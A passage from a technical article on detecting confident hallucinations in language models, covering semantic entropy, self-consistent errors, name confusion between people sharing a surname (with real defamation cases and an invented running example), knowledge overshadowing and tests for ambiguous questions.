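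| Model | Error rate | Overlap of certain errors | Overlap of least certain errors | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6% | 27% | 18% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% | 28% | 23% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.1% | 23% | 19% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 6.7% | 19% | 10% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 7.5% | 36% | 14% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 5.3% | 36% | 19% | 8% |

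Errors made with high certainty recurred much more often than chance would predict. In the base models, the least certain errors did too, so recurrence there is only weak evidence that high-certainty errors are a special class. The difference in recurrence between the two groups is clearer in two of the three instruction-tuned models.

One of the errors is much like the case of Ilse. Asked who wrote the song "The Climb", the base Llama model answered Miley Cyrus, who sang it. The first token had a probability of only 0.42, but the semantic entropy was practically 0, presumably because most of the remaining probability was on other wordings of the same answer. Asked which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, the instruction-tuned Llama model answered hydrogen, with a probability of 0.98. The correct answer is hydrogen chloride.

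Two of the six answers that the paper prints as errors look correct, however. A Gemma model answered that Molly Parker played the mother in *Lost in Space*, while the reference answer was June Lockhart. Lockhart played the role in the 1960s series and Parker in the 2018 remake. Another Gemma model answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of how many species live in an area. That is the standard term, but the reference answer was "biodiversity". Six examples can't establish a rate, but models would tend to be certain of correct answers that were marked as errors, so the range of 10 to 40 per cent may be too high.

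Simhi and colleagues also tested a common safeguard, withholding an answer when the model's certainty is below a threshold. They measured certainty using the first-token probability, the average improbability of the sampled answers, and the share of samples that were different strings. All three measures let a substantial share of the errors through, and counting different strings was the worst. A stricter threshold would stop more errors but also withhold more correct answers.

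### Facts that the model stores but does not produce

If a model answers a question correctly in one context and wrongly in another, the wrong answer can't be due to a missing fact. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use this to classify errors. They ask each question in 30 paraphrases that add no hints, with several instructions and five decoding settings. If the original answer was wrong, the question gets one of three labels:

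- semantic illusion, if any version brings back the correct answer
- expressed uncertainty, if none does but the model says at least once that it is unsure
- confabulation, if every answer is wrong and none expresses doubt

(Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" differently, for the arbitrary errors that their method targets.)

A correct answer shows that the model can produce the fact without further training. Failure on every tested phrasing is weaker evidence that it cannot, because the model may store the fact in a form that none of them retrieves. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this from the outside. Trying more paraphrases can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured rate of confabulation is an upper limit on how often the fact is out of reach.

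Their labels were fairly stable after about ten paraphrases, but the correct answer was rare even where the model could produce it. For the median semantic illusion, about 17 per cent of paraphrases produced the correct answer with a Gemma model and 13 per cent with a Llama model. If the paraphrases were independent, all ten would fail 16 per cent of the time with the Gemma model and 25 per cent with the Llama model. A majority vote over paraphrases would usually choose the false answer. A single dissenting answer is still useful to a checker, because it shows that the claim depends on how the question was asked.

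With the original wording of the question about Ilse, none of the five decoding settings would produce "She is still working", because one is greedy and the other four use top-p sampling with p at 0.80 or 0.95. A paraphrase could produce that answer only by changing the probabilities, and the error would then be a semantic illusion.

These labels don't correspond to high and low entropy. If Ilse was born in 1955 and every phrasing produces one of the four wrong years, the error is a confabulation, but its entropy of 1.99 bits would make it detectable. The false report of her death has an entropy of 0.24 bits whichever label it gets.

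The distinction between semantic illusions and confabulations matters more for correcting errors than for finding them. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 detection and mitigation methods on two models and found that mitigation worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. Detectors flagged expressed uncertainty more often than either kind of confident error, so many of their successes were on questions where the model itself could express doubt. For confabulations, signals from the model's internal state were more informative than those from its output, which fits Tan and colleagues' probe results.

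Published tests often report a single error rate, which hides these differences. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 35 per cent defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and 23 per cent treated detecting it as a different task from estimating uncertainty. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should separate the two tasks, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

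### Disagreement and reliability

Researchers disagree about what semantic entropy measures. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) calls it "a reliable unsupervised signal for factual reliability". Joseph Hoche and six co-authors reject this reading in the title of their May 2026 working paper, *Semantic Uncertainty Measures Disagreement, Not Reliability*. Hoche and colleagues cite that paper in their later work on equivalence tests as a warning against confusing disagreement with reliability.

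Reliability depends on whether a model's answers match the facts, so it can change independently of how much the answers disagree with each other. If Ilse died tomorrow, a model's consistent answer that she is working would become false, but the entropy of its answers would stay the same.

Defenders of semantic entropy can reply that Farquhar and colleagues never claimed to detect systematic errors, and that the scores still distinguish correct from incorrect answers well above chance, with average AUROCs as high as 0.79. This reply is compatible with the warning that agreement among answers does not show that a claim is true.

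Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 700 correctly and 300 wrongly. When each question is sampled ten times, all ten samples agree for 90 per cent of the correct answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. That gives 750 answers with full agreement, of which 630 are correct and 120 are wrong. Their error rate is 16 per cent, compared with 30 per cent overall. Used as a score, agreement has an AUROC of 0.75, close to the published results. It is useful for deciding which answers to check first, but it does not show that an answer is true.

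Now suppose a better model follows the trend Tan and colleagues found. Its inconsistent errors fall from 180 to 60, its self-consistent errors stay at 120, and samples still agree for 90 per cent of its correct answers. The overall error rate drops from 30 to 18 per cent, but the error rate among answers with full agreement only drops from 16 to 14 per cent, and the AUROC falls to 0.62. A score that worked well on an older model may therefore work less well on a newer one, so a checker should remeasure the error rate among agreeing answers whenever the model changes.

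### What each outcome permits

The table applies only if the checker has grouped the answers correctly. The case in its last row can occur only when a sentence doesn't fully identify the person.

| Wordings | Meanings | Example | What the checker may conclude | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | Ten times "She died in 2016", about Ilse | The model would probably make the same claim again | Needed to establish that the claim is true |
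| Vary | Agree | "She died in 2016", "She passed away in 2016" | The model varies its wording but would probably make the same claim again | Needed just as much, since varied wording is not evidence against the claim |
| Vary | Vary | Ilse was born in 1958, 1961, 1963 or 1966 | The model has not settled on one answer, and at most one of these years is right | Needed to find the right year, which may not be among them |
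| Agree | Vary | "Tarnowick died in 2016", meaning Ilse in some answers and Konrad in others | Nothing about either chemist until each answer identifies the person | Needed after establishing whom each answer is about |

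## How two people with one surname become one in an answer

The false answer about Ilse gives her the year of death of Konrad Tarnowick, a chemist who died in 2016. An answer that attributes one person's facts to another is a merged identity, and it is a likely source of confident errors. When a model makes up Ilse's birth year, it has little basis for favoring 1958 over 1961, so its probability spreads over several years. But a model that gives her Konrad's year of death has one definite year to draw on, perhaps one that appeared many times in its training data. A careless check can even seem to confirm the answer, because a search for a chemist called Tarnowick who died in 2016 will find Konrad.

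### Three documented cases

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax in Nova Scotia, cancelled a 19 December concert by the Cape Breton fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. Its leaders had read a false summary about him by AI Overviews, the Google feature that writes an answer above the search results. According to Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*, MacIsaac told reporters that the summary described him as convicted of sexual assault, internet luring, assaulting a woman and attempting to assault a minor, and as listed on the national sex offender registry. None of this was true of him. He later learned that the claims came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname.

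The First Nation apologised and attributed the cancellation to "mistaken identity caused by an AI error", The Globe and Mail reported in *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). Google's spokesperson replied that AI Overviews change frequently, and that the company uses cases where they misinterpret web content or miss context to improve its systems. A search for MacIsaac's name alone then stopped producing an AI biography. A search for his name and a town connected to the other man still returned a summary falsely stating that he had been "convicted of sexual assault", but that later disappeared too. The second query already combined details of the two men, which probably made the system more likely to merge them.

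MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026 for $1.5 million. In his statement of claim, quoted in Global News' *Alleged defamation*, he blamed the "defective design" of AI Overviews and argued that Google knew, or ought to have known, that the feature could return false information. Ridder reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* that he filed a notice of discontinuance on 29 July 2026 and that neither side immediately commented. The suit ended without a judgment, so no court has established how the system merged the two men.

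Dave Barry, an American humour columnist, had a similar experience in July 2025. "I found out about my death the way everybody finds out everything: from Google," he wrote in *Death by AI*. Google had suggested the question "What happened to Dave Barry?" and answered that he had died on 20 November 2024. In a passage quoted by Ground News' *Dave Barry Is Told by AI that He's Dead*, he concedes that Google got his photograph and Pulitzer Prize right.

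The man who died was another Dave Barry, a political activist from Dorchester, Massachusetts. PPC Land, a marketing news site, says that the activist died in 2016 and that Google gave the columnist's date of death as 20 November 2024. The Dorchester Reporter's tribute to the activist, *In Memoriam*, says he died "last Nov. 20" after a long fight with cancer. In July 2025, those words would mean November 2024. The system may well have copied them from the old tribute without accounting for when it was written, though nobody has confirmed this. If so, the day and month were correct for the activist, but the year was wrong for both men.

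Barry's attempts to correct the answer changed it several times. In PPC Land's account, Google first removed accurate information about his career but still reported him dead, then added details of the activist's life. Later it described him as alive but made new mistakes about his work. It then reported him dead again, and after that it acknowledged "some confusion" and listed him as alive.

In *What Happened to Dave Barry?*, Engst put the same question to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and You.com, and all five answered acceptably. He suspects that Google gives up some accuracy for speed. Google answered a question about Engst himself in 0.19 seconds, while the other services took 3 to 15 seconds to begin. In the discussion below the article, he points out that asking what happened to somebody presupposes doubt about whether the person is still alive or active, a fault that the question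 about Ilse shares.

In the third case, Peter Rukavina, a Canadian writer, printer and developer, searched for his own name on Kagi, a paid search engine. He reports that Kagi's "quick answer" described his work and blog correctly but added that he had died in 2012 after a setback in hospital. A reader commented that another Peter Rukavina had died.

Nobody has published token probabilities for any of these answers, so we don't know how certain the systems were internally. The answers Barry got changed over several days, but this doesn't show whether the system was uncertain, because he was sending corrections during that time and Google may have been changing the pages or settings behind the answer. At any given moment, ten samples from the same model and prompt could still have agreed.

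The cases also differ in how much of the name is shared. Barry and Rukavina each share a full name with a man who died, so a question containing only that name fits two people. The reports on MacIsaac mention only a shared surname, so his case is the closest to Ilse's.

### When pages about both people reach the model

AI Overviews and Kagi's quick answers both summarise web pages. Such systems search for pages that match the question and add passages from them to the model's context, the text it processes before answering. The model then writes its answer from those passages. A search for a name can return pages about everybody who has it. If one passage says that Ilse Tarnowick runs a laboratory and the next says that Tarnowick died in 2016, the model can combine them into one biography with a source for each claim, even if the passages are about different people.

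All three cases fit this route. MacIsaac traced the false claims to articles about the other man, Google mentioned misread web content in its reply, and Barry's date of death looks copied. A reader who commented on Rukavina's post argued that the quick answer had summarised the search results as intended, and that telling people apart is hard in a single pass. The models behind these features were presumably also trained on text about some of these people, so what they learned then may have contributed.

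Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, measured how certain models are when their context misleads them. They used Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Fanar 9B, a model built mainly for Arabic. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, with passages that contained the answers, and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the passages to be plausible but wrong. Each model answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the false one.

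With false passages, the models answered many questions wrong in nearly every attempt. Zhou and colleagues picked out the questions that a model answered correctly in more than 60 per cent of attempts without a passage and in fewer than 40 per cent with the false one. On these questions, the model could produce the right answer from memory, but the passage overrode it. All three models became more certain, Gemma most clearly and Fanar only modestly, although a conflict between memory and context ought to make a model less certain.

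Their measure of uncertainty is not entropy. It uses the raw scores that the model computes before converting them to probabilities. With s₁ to s_K as the K highest scores at a position, the uncertainty is

K / Σ (s_k + 1)

so high scores mean low uncertainty. For each answer they averaged the smallest values, which describe its most certain tokens. Those may not include the name or date that is wrong.

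Raw scores can also mislead, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the paper's opening example, Qwen has to name the president of the United States. Without context, its first token is "Joe", with a score of 30.62. When the prompt includes a sentence claiming that an Oliver Trump won the 2024 election, the first piece of "Oliver" scores 45.28. Converted to probabilities, the five scores listed in each case give 0.984 for "Joe" and over 0.99999 for the start of "Oliver". In this example, the model did become more certain of its answer, even though that answer combined a false first name with a real politician's surname.

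The rewritten passages gave the model one false account, and none deliberately mixed two real people. A search for Tarnowick, however, might return a true page about each chemist. The experiment doesn't show whether Ilse's own page would make the model less confident or give it more details to merge.

Copying from a passage can reduce phrasing uncertainty as well. Suppose the model has Konrad's obituary in its context and answers "She passed away in 2016" with probability 0.97, "She died in 2016" with 0.02 and "She is still working" with 0.01 (invented figures again). The entropy over wordings falls from 1.66 to 0.22 bits, and the entropy over meanings from 0.24 to 0.08. The obituary that caused the error would therefore make a checker who relied on either entropy trust the answer more.

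Zhou and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internal states to predict wrong answers. On TriviaQA, the best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.82, barely better than the 0.77 to 0.81 of average token log-probability. The gap was wider on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. There the best probes scored 0.73 to 0.79 and log-probability scored 0.55 to 0.60. But the team appears to have run these tests without giving the models any passages, so the scores don't show whether a probe would catch an error that came from the context.

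### When the better-documented person dominates

A model that answers without searching has only what it learned in training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) coined the term "knowledge overshadowing" in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. It refers to a failure on questions with several conditions, where one condition dominates and the model neglects another. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and answered with Kim Jong Un, who fits the country but not the profession.

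Their definition divides a statement into words that it shares with other statements, words that distinguish it, and an output. For the two chemists, the shared words are "What happened to Tarnowick?", the distinguishing word is "Konrad" or "Ilse", and the outputs are "died in 2016" and "still working". Suppose the training text contains m statements about Konrad and n about Ilse, with m larger than n. Overshadowing occurs when the model receives the question about Ilse and produces Konrad's output. The relative hallucination rate compares this with how often the model gets Konrad right:

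R = P(died in 2016 | question about Ilse) / P(died in 2016 | question about Konrad)

The model in the running example gives the death a probability of 0.96 for both chemists, so R is 1 and its answer doesn't depend on the first name.

Zhang and colleagues studied how R changes with relative popularity P, relative length L, and model size S. P is m/n. L is the number of tokens in the question divided by the number that distinguish it. For example, "What happened to Ilse Tarnowick?" has six tokens if each word and the question mark count as one, and only "Ilse" distinguishes it, so L is 6.

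To control these quantities exactly, they trained models on artificial sentences made of randomly drawn tokens. They varied P from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100 and S from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, one at a time. In each case R rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the quantity:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

The other symbols are constants fitted to the results. Because the law is logarithmic, multiplying P by a fixed factor always adds the same amount to R. For example, if R were 0.2 at a popularity of 5 and 0.4 at 25, it would be 0.6 at 125.

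With those invented values, R would reach 1 at 3,125 and keep rising. But R above 1 would mean the model reports Konrad's death more often when asked about Ilse than when asked about Konrad, which is hard to believe. The line must therefore flatten somewhere, but the experiments stopped at 100. The law also doesn't predict what happens when popularity and length change together, because it consists of three separate formulas.

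The increase with model size is the least expected of the three. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently and lose distinctions that only a few examples support. This explanation would fit Tan and colleagues' finding that larger models make about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, although they did not study confusable names.

They next tested whether the law, fitted to artificial sentences, could predict errors in ordinary language. They fine-tuned models on invented facts about times, places, gender and other subjects. In one set, five events took place in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul, but the models tended to answer Dubai for all six. On average, the predicted rates were off by 8.0 per cent of the measured rate, which would be four percentage points for a measured rate of 50 per cent.

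The paper has much less evidence from a model trained on real text. OLMo 7B's training corpus is public, so the researchers could count how often each combination appears in it. Asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. OLMo also named Fei-Fei Li, so the count of zero probably reflects a narrow way of counting. The paper gives only five such examples and describes them as confirmation, which is too strong.

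None of the tests involved people who share a surname, so applying the law to Ilse and Konrad is an inference. The closest example involved two papers with similar titles. DeepSeek-V3 was asked who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* and named Kaplan, an author of the other, better-known paper on scaling laws.

If it does apply, it has an awkward consequence for anyone measuring uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues describe overshadowing as a collapse of the distribution for the full question into the distribution for its shared words. The model would answer as if somebody had asked only about "Tarnowick". Assume that the first name has no effect whatever and that the model reproduces the proportions in its training text. Konrad's death then gets a probability of m/(m + n):

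| Statements about Konrad for each one about Ilse | Probability that the answer reports a death | Entropy over meanings, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

A ratio of 24 to 1 reproduces the running example. As the ratio grows, the false answer becomes more common and its entropy falls, so semantic entropy would work worst where mergers are most common. Real models won't follow the proportions this closely. Greedy decoding would choose the death at any ratio above 1.

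Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, based on an upper limit they derive for a model's error on the popular statements. One term of that limit is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of those statements, so a hundred times as many statements about Konrad would make the term ten times smaller. That is a reason to expect the model to learn Konrad's facts well, but it doesn't prove that the model will apply those facts to Ilse, because the limit covers only the popular statements.

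Their correction for overshadowing, called CoDA, compares the model's probabilities with and without the neglected word. It hides one word of the question at a time to find the one being neglected, and then scores each possible next token y by

log P(y | full question) − log P(y | question with the word hidden)

Suppose hiding "Ilse" changes the probability of the death from 0.96 to 0.99 and that of "still working" from 0.04 to 0.01. If each claim is a single token, the death scores −0.03 and "still working" scores 1.39, so the method selects "still working", which is true. If hiding the name changed neither probability, both scores would be 0 and the method couldn't help. A separate rule excludes tokens with less than 1 per cent of the top token's probability, because otherwise very unlikely words could score highest.

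With Llama 2 7B, the correction raised the share of exactly correct answers from 41.4 to 65.0 per cent on questions about the time of events, and from 20.8 to 46.8 per cent on artificial sentences. A method that samples several answers and keeps the most consistent one lowered the uncorrected figures to 40.2 and 16.4 per cent, as one would expect if the samples mostly repeat the dominant fact.

In the documented cases, the better-known person seems to receive the lesser-known person's facts, which is the opposite of what overshadowing predicts. The columnist Dave Barry is surely much better documented than the Dorchester activist of the same name, so overshadowing should attribute the columnist's Pulitzer Prize to the activist. Instead, the activist's death was attributed to the columnist. Likewise, another man's convictions were attributed to MacIsaac, a well-known musician. This is a further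 reason to blame retrieval for both errors. However, the total number of pages about each person may be the wrong count. On the narrower subject of how a Dave Barry died, there was a tribute to the activist and nothing about the columnist, who was alive.

### Whether a familiar name is enough

A model with little information about Ilse could also indicate that in its answer. Research on models' internal states suggests how a name might prevent this.

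Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which express a model's internal state as a sum of a few active features drawn from a large set. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they left out the rest. They then measured how often each feature was active at the last token of known names and of unknown ones.

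Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and the best of them worked for all four types. In the smaller model, one feature for known names responds to LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*. The corresponding feature for unknown names responds to Wilson Brown, an invented player, to "20 Angry Men" and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features influence the answer by strengthening them in the chat version of the model and asking 100 questions about unknown names. The 2-billion-parameter model refused to answer almost every time when they strengthened the unknown-name feature, and slightly less often than usual when they strengthened the known-name feature. It normally declined to give details about Wilson Brown, but invented them when they strengthened the known-name feature. The effects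 were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The added signal was about twice as large as the model's internal state at that point, so these results show what the features can do at high strength, but not necessarily what they do normally. In another test, which avoids this problem, the researchers changed the model's weights so that it could no longer express the unknown-name feature. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the model normally uses the feature when it declines to answer.

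*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal mechanisms of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declines questions about unfamiliar subjects by default, but features for known entities can switch this refusal off, sometimes wrongly. Claude declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but made things up when the researchers added a signal of familiarity. A review of the paper gives the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as an example of someone whose name could be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even if the model lacks the fact asked for.

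Neither the Gemma experiments nor these accounts of the Claude work test whether a familiar surname alone has the same effect as a familiar name, so the claim that it does is an inference. The way models process names gives it some support. Ferrando and colleagues found that early parts of the network gather a name into its last token, and later parts extract facts from there. The last token of "Ilse Tarnowick" is part of the surname, so it is the same as the last token of Konrad's name. If too little information about "Ilse" reached that position, the surname could switch off the refusal and lead the model to facts about Konrad.

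Some of the examples count against this. Brown is a very familiar surname, yet the model treated Wilson Brown as unknown. Changing one number in a famous film title also made it unfamiliar. The features therefore seem to respond to the whole name, at least in these cases. But thousands of people are called Brown, so the surname doesn't identify anyone in particular, while a rare one like Tarnowick might identify Konrad almost by itself.

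Researchers could test this by pairing the rare surname of one well-known person with invented first names. They would need to record whether the known-name feature becomes active and whose facts the model gives. If "Ilse Tarnowick" activated the feature, a detector based on it would mark her name as familiar without showing that the model's facts were about Konrad.

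## Testing whether the answer is about the right person

The model's answers now consistently give 2016 as the year Ilse Tarnowick died, and more samples would only repeat that claim. The fourth step is to check whether the claim is really about Ilse. This check starts with the question, because if the question fits several people, the answers can differ or agree for reasons unrelated to the information the model has about her.

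### A question that fits two people

"What happened to Tarnowick?" has two correct answers, since Konrad died in 2016 and Ilse is still working. A model with both facts might give each answer half the time, for an entropy of 1 bit. This spread over answers is question ambiguity, which arises because the question fits more than one person. A model with no information about either chemist that guessed evenly between the two answers would also have an entropy of 1 bit. It is useful to distinguish the two cases because the first calls for a clearer question and the second for more information.

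An early method for this, input clarification ensembling, comes from Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, such as "Tarnowick means Konrad Tarnowick". The model under test then answers the question with each clarification attached. The entropy of all the answers together has two parts:

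H(answers) = I(answers; clarifications) + average H(answers under one clarification)

The first term on the right is the mutual information, which measures how much the answers depend on the choice of clarification. Hou and colleagues attribute it to ambiguity in the question. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the question is clear, which mostly reflects what the model doesn't know.

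Here are three invented models, with both clarifications equally likely:

| Model | Reports a death if asked about Konrad | Reports a death if asked about Ilse | Total entropy | Due to the question | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both facts | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Running example | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

The method separates the first two models correctly. In the last row the question is just as ambiguous, but the method attributes no uncertainty to the ambiguity because the model gives the same answers about both chemists. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, call this suppression: a model may apply information about one reading of a question to another, which hides the ambiguity. Their own method therefore leaves out the answers, groups the clarifications by meaning and computes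 the entropy over the groups. For the question about Tarnowick, this gives 1 bit with all three models.

Hou and colleagues tested how well their first term recognises ambiguous questions, using GPT-3.5 and 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search questions that annotators marked as ambiguous or clear. The AUROC, here the chance that an ambiguous question scores higher than a clear one, was 0.717, against 0.549 for semantic entropy. It rose to 0.898 when they used the dataset's own clarifications, so much of the shortfall came from interpretations the language model had not listed. Nahum and colleagues report an average of 0.633 over three test sets, against 0.609 for methods that compare answers. The gain in accuracy is small, but their method uses between a twenty-sixth and a quarter of the output tokens.

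An AUROC of 0.63 isn't much help with a single question. A search that finds two chemists called Tarnowick is a more reliable sign that the surname is ambiguous.

### Agreement on an ambiguous question

Ambiguous questions often don't raise the semantic entropy. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, took 539 clear questions with one correct answer each and had GPT-5 replace the specific references with vague ones. Annotators confirmed that nobody could answer the new versions without more information. The researchers then tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models. They measured how much discarding the most uncertain answers improved the remaining ones, on a scale where random discarding gets 0 and a perfect uncertainty score gets 1.

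Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the clear questions and 0.444 when the ambiguous ones were added. All 16 scores fell. Part of the drop comes from the marking, which counted any direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong. But the uncertainty scores should have flagged those answers, and mostly didn't. The models tended to pick one reading and stick to it. Gemma 3 12B's answers to ambiguous questions even had lower uncertainty than its wrong answers to clear ones.

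A model that always takes "Tarnowick" to mean Konrad could report a death in all ten answers. The entropy of those answers would be 0 and each would be true of Konrad, but they would mislead a reader who wanted to know about Ilse.

In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found that semantic entropy distinguished AmbigQA's ambiguous questions from its clear ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 in Llama 3.1 8B, close to Hou's figure from a different model. Classifiers trained on the model's internal state reached 0.71 to 0.73. High uncertainty predicted errors well on clear questions but poorly on ambiguous ones. They also cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues that scores based on agreement are guaranteed to track a model's lack of knowledge only when the question itself leaves no uncertainty.

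According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, about 16 per cent of the questions in TriviaQA are ambiguous, although researchers usually treat them as clear. Some of the disagreement measured with semantic entropy on TriviaQA, described in earlier sections, may therefore have come from ambiguity in the questions.

### Guessing or asking

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured what models do when a question omits the person or thing it is about. They asked five open models 142 factual questions in full and again with the main reference removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They kept the same correct answer for both versions, so an answer that was true of another chief counted as wrong.

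The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7 per cent of the shortened questions. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0 per cent of the time, compared with 39.1 per cent for the full questions. In 469 cases a model answered both versions. It answered only the full version correctly in 97 of these cases, and only the shortened version correctly in 20.

Only 27 of the 471 answers to shortened questions (5.7 per cent) named the person or thing the model had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing. A reader who asked about "this chief" would therefore rarely learn which chief the answer was about.

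The study has some weaknesses. Its raters first marked nearly all the requests for clarification as answers, mostly wrong ones, and the researchers later corrected this in an AI-assisted review. Fourteen of the questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never received. Leaving these out lowers the error rates to 34.1 and 48.8 per cent, but the gap between them remains.

Goloburda and colleagues, by contrast, report that models almost never asked for clarification. The two studies used different models, questions and instructions, and it isn't clear which of these explains the difference. A question about "this chief" is obviously missing a name, whereas "What happened to Tarnowick?" looks complete, so models might well ask for clarification less often when given only a surname.

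If it's unclear which person a question is about, the system can ask the user. Hou and colleagues suggest showing a list of clarifications whenever the uncertainty due to the question exceeds a threshold. They also found that answering several clarifications made it more likely that the user would get the answer they wanted. But a model with far more information about Konrad may list only him, so the list should include an option for someone else, with room to type a name or a detail. If the user knows only the surname and can't choose, the system can give a separate answer for each Tarnowick, with the full name in each.

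"What happened to Ilse Tarnowick?" is clear to a human reader, so the model doesn't need to ask the user to clarify it. The model may still answer as if the question were about Konrad. The five tests below check for that mistake, though apparently no one has measured their error rates on people like Ilse.

### Adding details and asking again

The first test is to describe Ilse more fully and repeat the question. Some simple arithmetic shows what this can reveal. Suppose the model treats the name as Konrad's with a weight of 0.95 and as Ilse's with a weight of 0.05. Under the first reading it always reports a death, and under the second it does so with probability 0.2. The total probability of a death is then

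0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96

This is the figure from the running example. The weights are invented only for the calculation, since a real network may contain nothing that corresponds to them.

Now suppose the checker adds details that fit only Ilse, and these reduce Konrad's weight to 0.10:

0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.28

With the added details, the semantic entropy rises from 0.24 to 0.86 bits. Hou's formula, with the two readings in place of the clarifications, shows where the increase comes from. The model's uncertainty about Ilse herself is 0.72 bits, the entropy of two answers with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. At first the reading about Ilse had only 5 per cent of the weight, so this uncertainty contributed 0.04 bits. With the details, that reading has 90 per cent of the weight and the contribution is 0.65 bits. The choice between the two people contributes about 0.21 bits both times.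 The model's knowledge uncertainty about Ilse was there from the start, but it had little effect on the entropy at first because the original question produced few answers about her.

The new answers are true 72 per cent of the time instead of 4 per cent, but an automatic filter based on entropy would rate them as less reliable. If a model had little uncertainty about either person, its answers could also change from consistently false to consistently true with no change in entropy, so the checker needs to compare the claims as well as the scores. This takes few samples in this example, because with the details added, at least one of three answers would be "still working" about 98 per cent of the time.

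The details have to distinguish Ilse from Konrad, so "the chemist" is not enough. They should also come from a reliable source about her, because details from the model's earlier answers may be about Konrad.

The main danger is that the details in the question lead the model to the answer the checker expects. "What happened to Ilse Tarnowick, who runs a laboratory in Graz?" implies that she is alive. The model might then answer "she is still working" about anybody, and the checker would learn nothing. A fact about the past is safer. If Ilse studied in Graz and Konrad in Leiden (both invented), the checker can ask about "Ilse Tarnowick, who studied in Graz". The checker can test whether a wording is leading by using it for Konrad as well. If the model also says that "Konrad Tarnowick, who runs a laboratory in Leiden" is still working, the wording is producing the answer.

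An unchanged answer doesn't confirm the claim either. The model may never have come across the detail, in which case the weights stay as they were. Or it may have learned Konrad's death as a fact about Ilse, in line with the suppression that Nahum and colleagues describe. If it reports a death with probability 0.96 under both readings, reducing Konrad's weight to 0.10 has no effect:

0.10 × 0.96 + 0.90 × 0.96 = 0.96

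The answer would also stay the same if the claim were true.

### Asking who she is, and changing the first name

The second test is to open a new conversation and ask "Who is Ilse Tarnowick?" before asking what happened to her. Asking directly makes sense because the models' answers in Sadi and colleagues' study seldom identified the person unprompted. If the description says that Ilse studied in Leiden, the model is using facts about Konrad, and this confusion probably also explains the reported death.

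A correct description is weaker evidence, because the model can describe Ilse accurately and still add Konrad's death in the next answer. The description also becomes part of the input for that next answer. If the model begins with "Ilse Tarnowick was a chemist", the past tense makes it more likely to report a death. If the model has no information about her, it may invent a career, and the second answer will probably fit that invention. The checker therefore has to compare the description with both a source about Ilse and the later answer.

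The third test changes only the first name in the question. The checker asks about Ilse, Konrad and an invented person such as Oda Tarnowick, several times each.

| Answers | What they suggest |
|---|---|
| All three died in 2016 | The surname alone is probably producing the claim |
| Ilse and Konrad died in 2016, and the model has no information about Oda | The model distinguishes some first names, but may have merged these two people |
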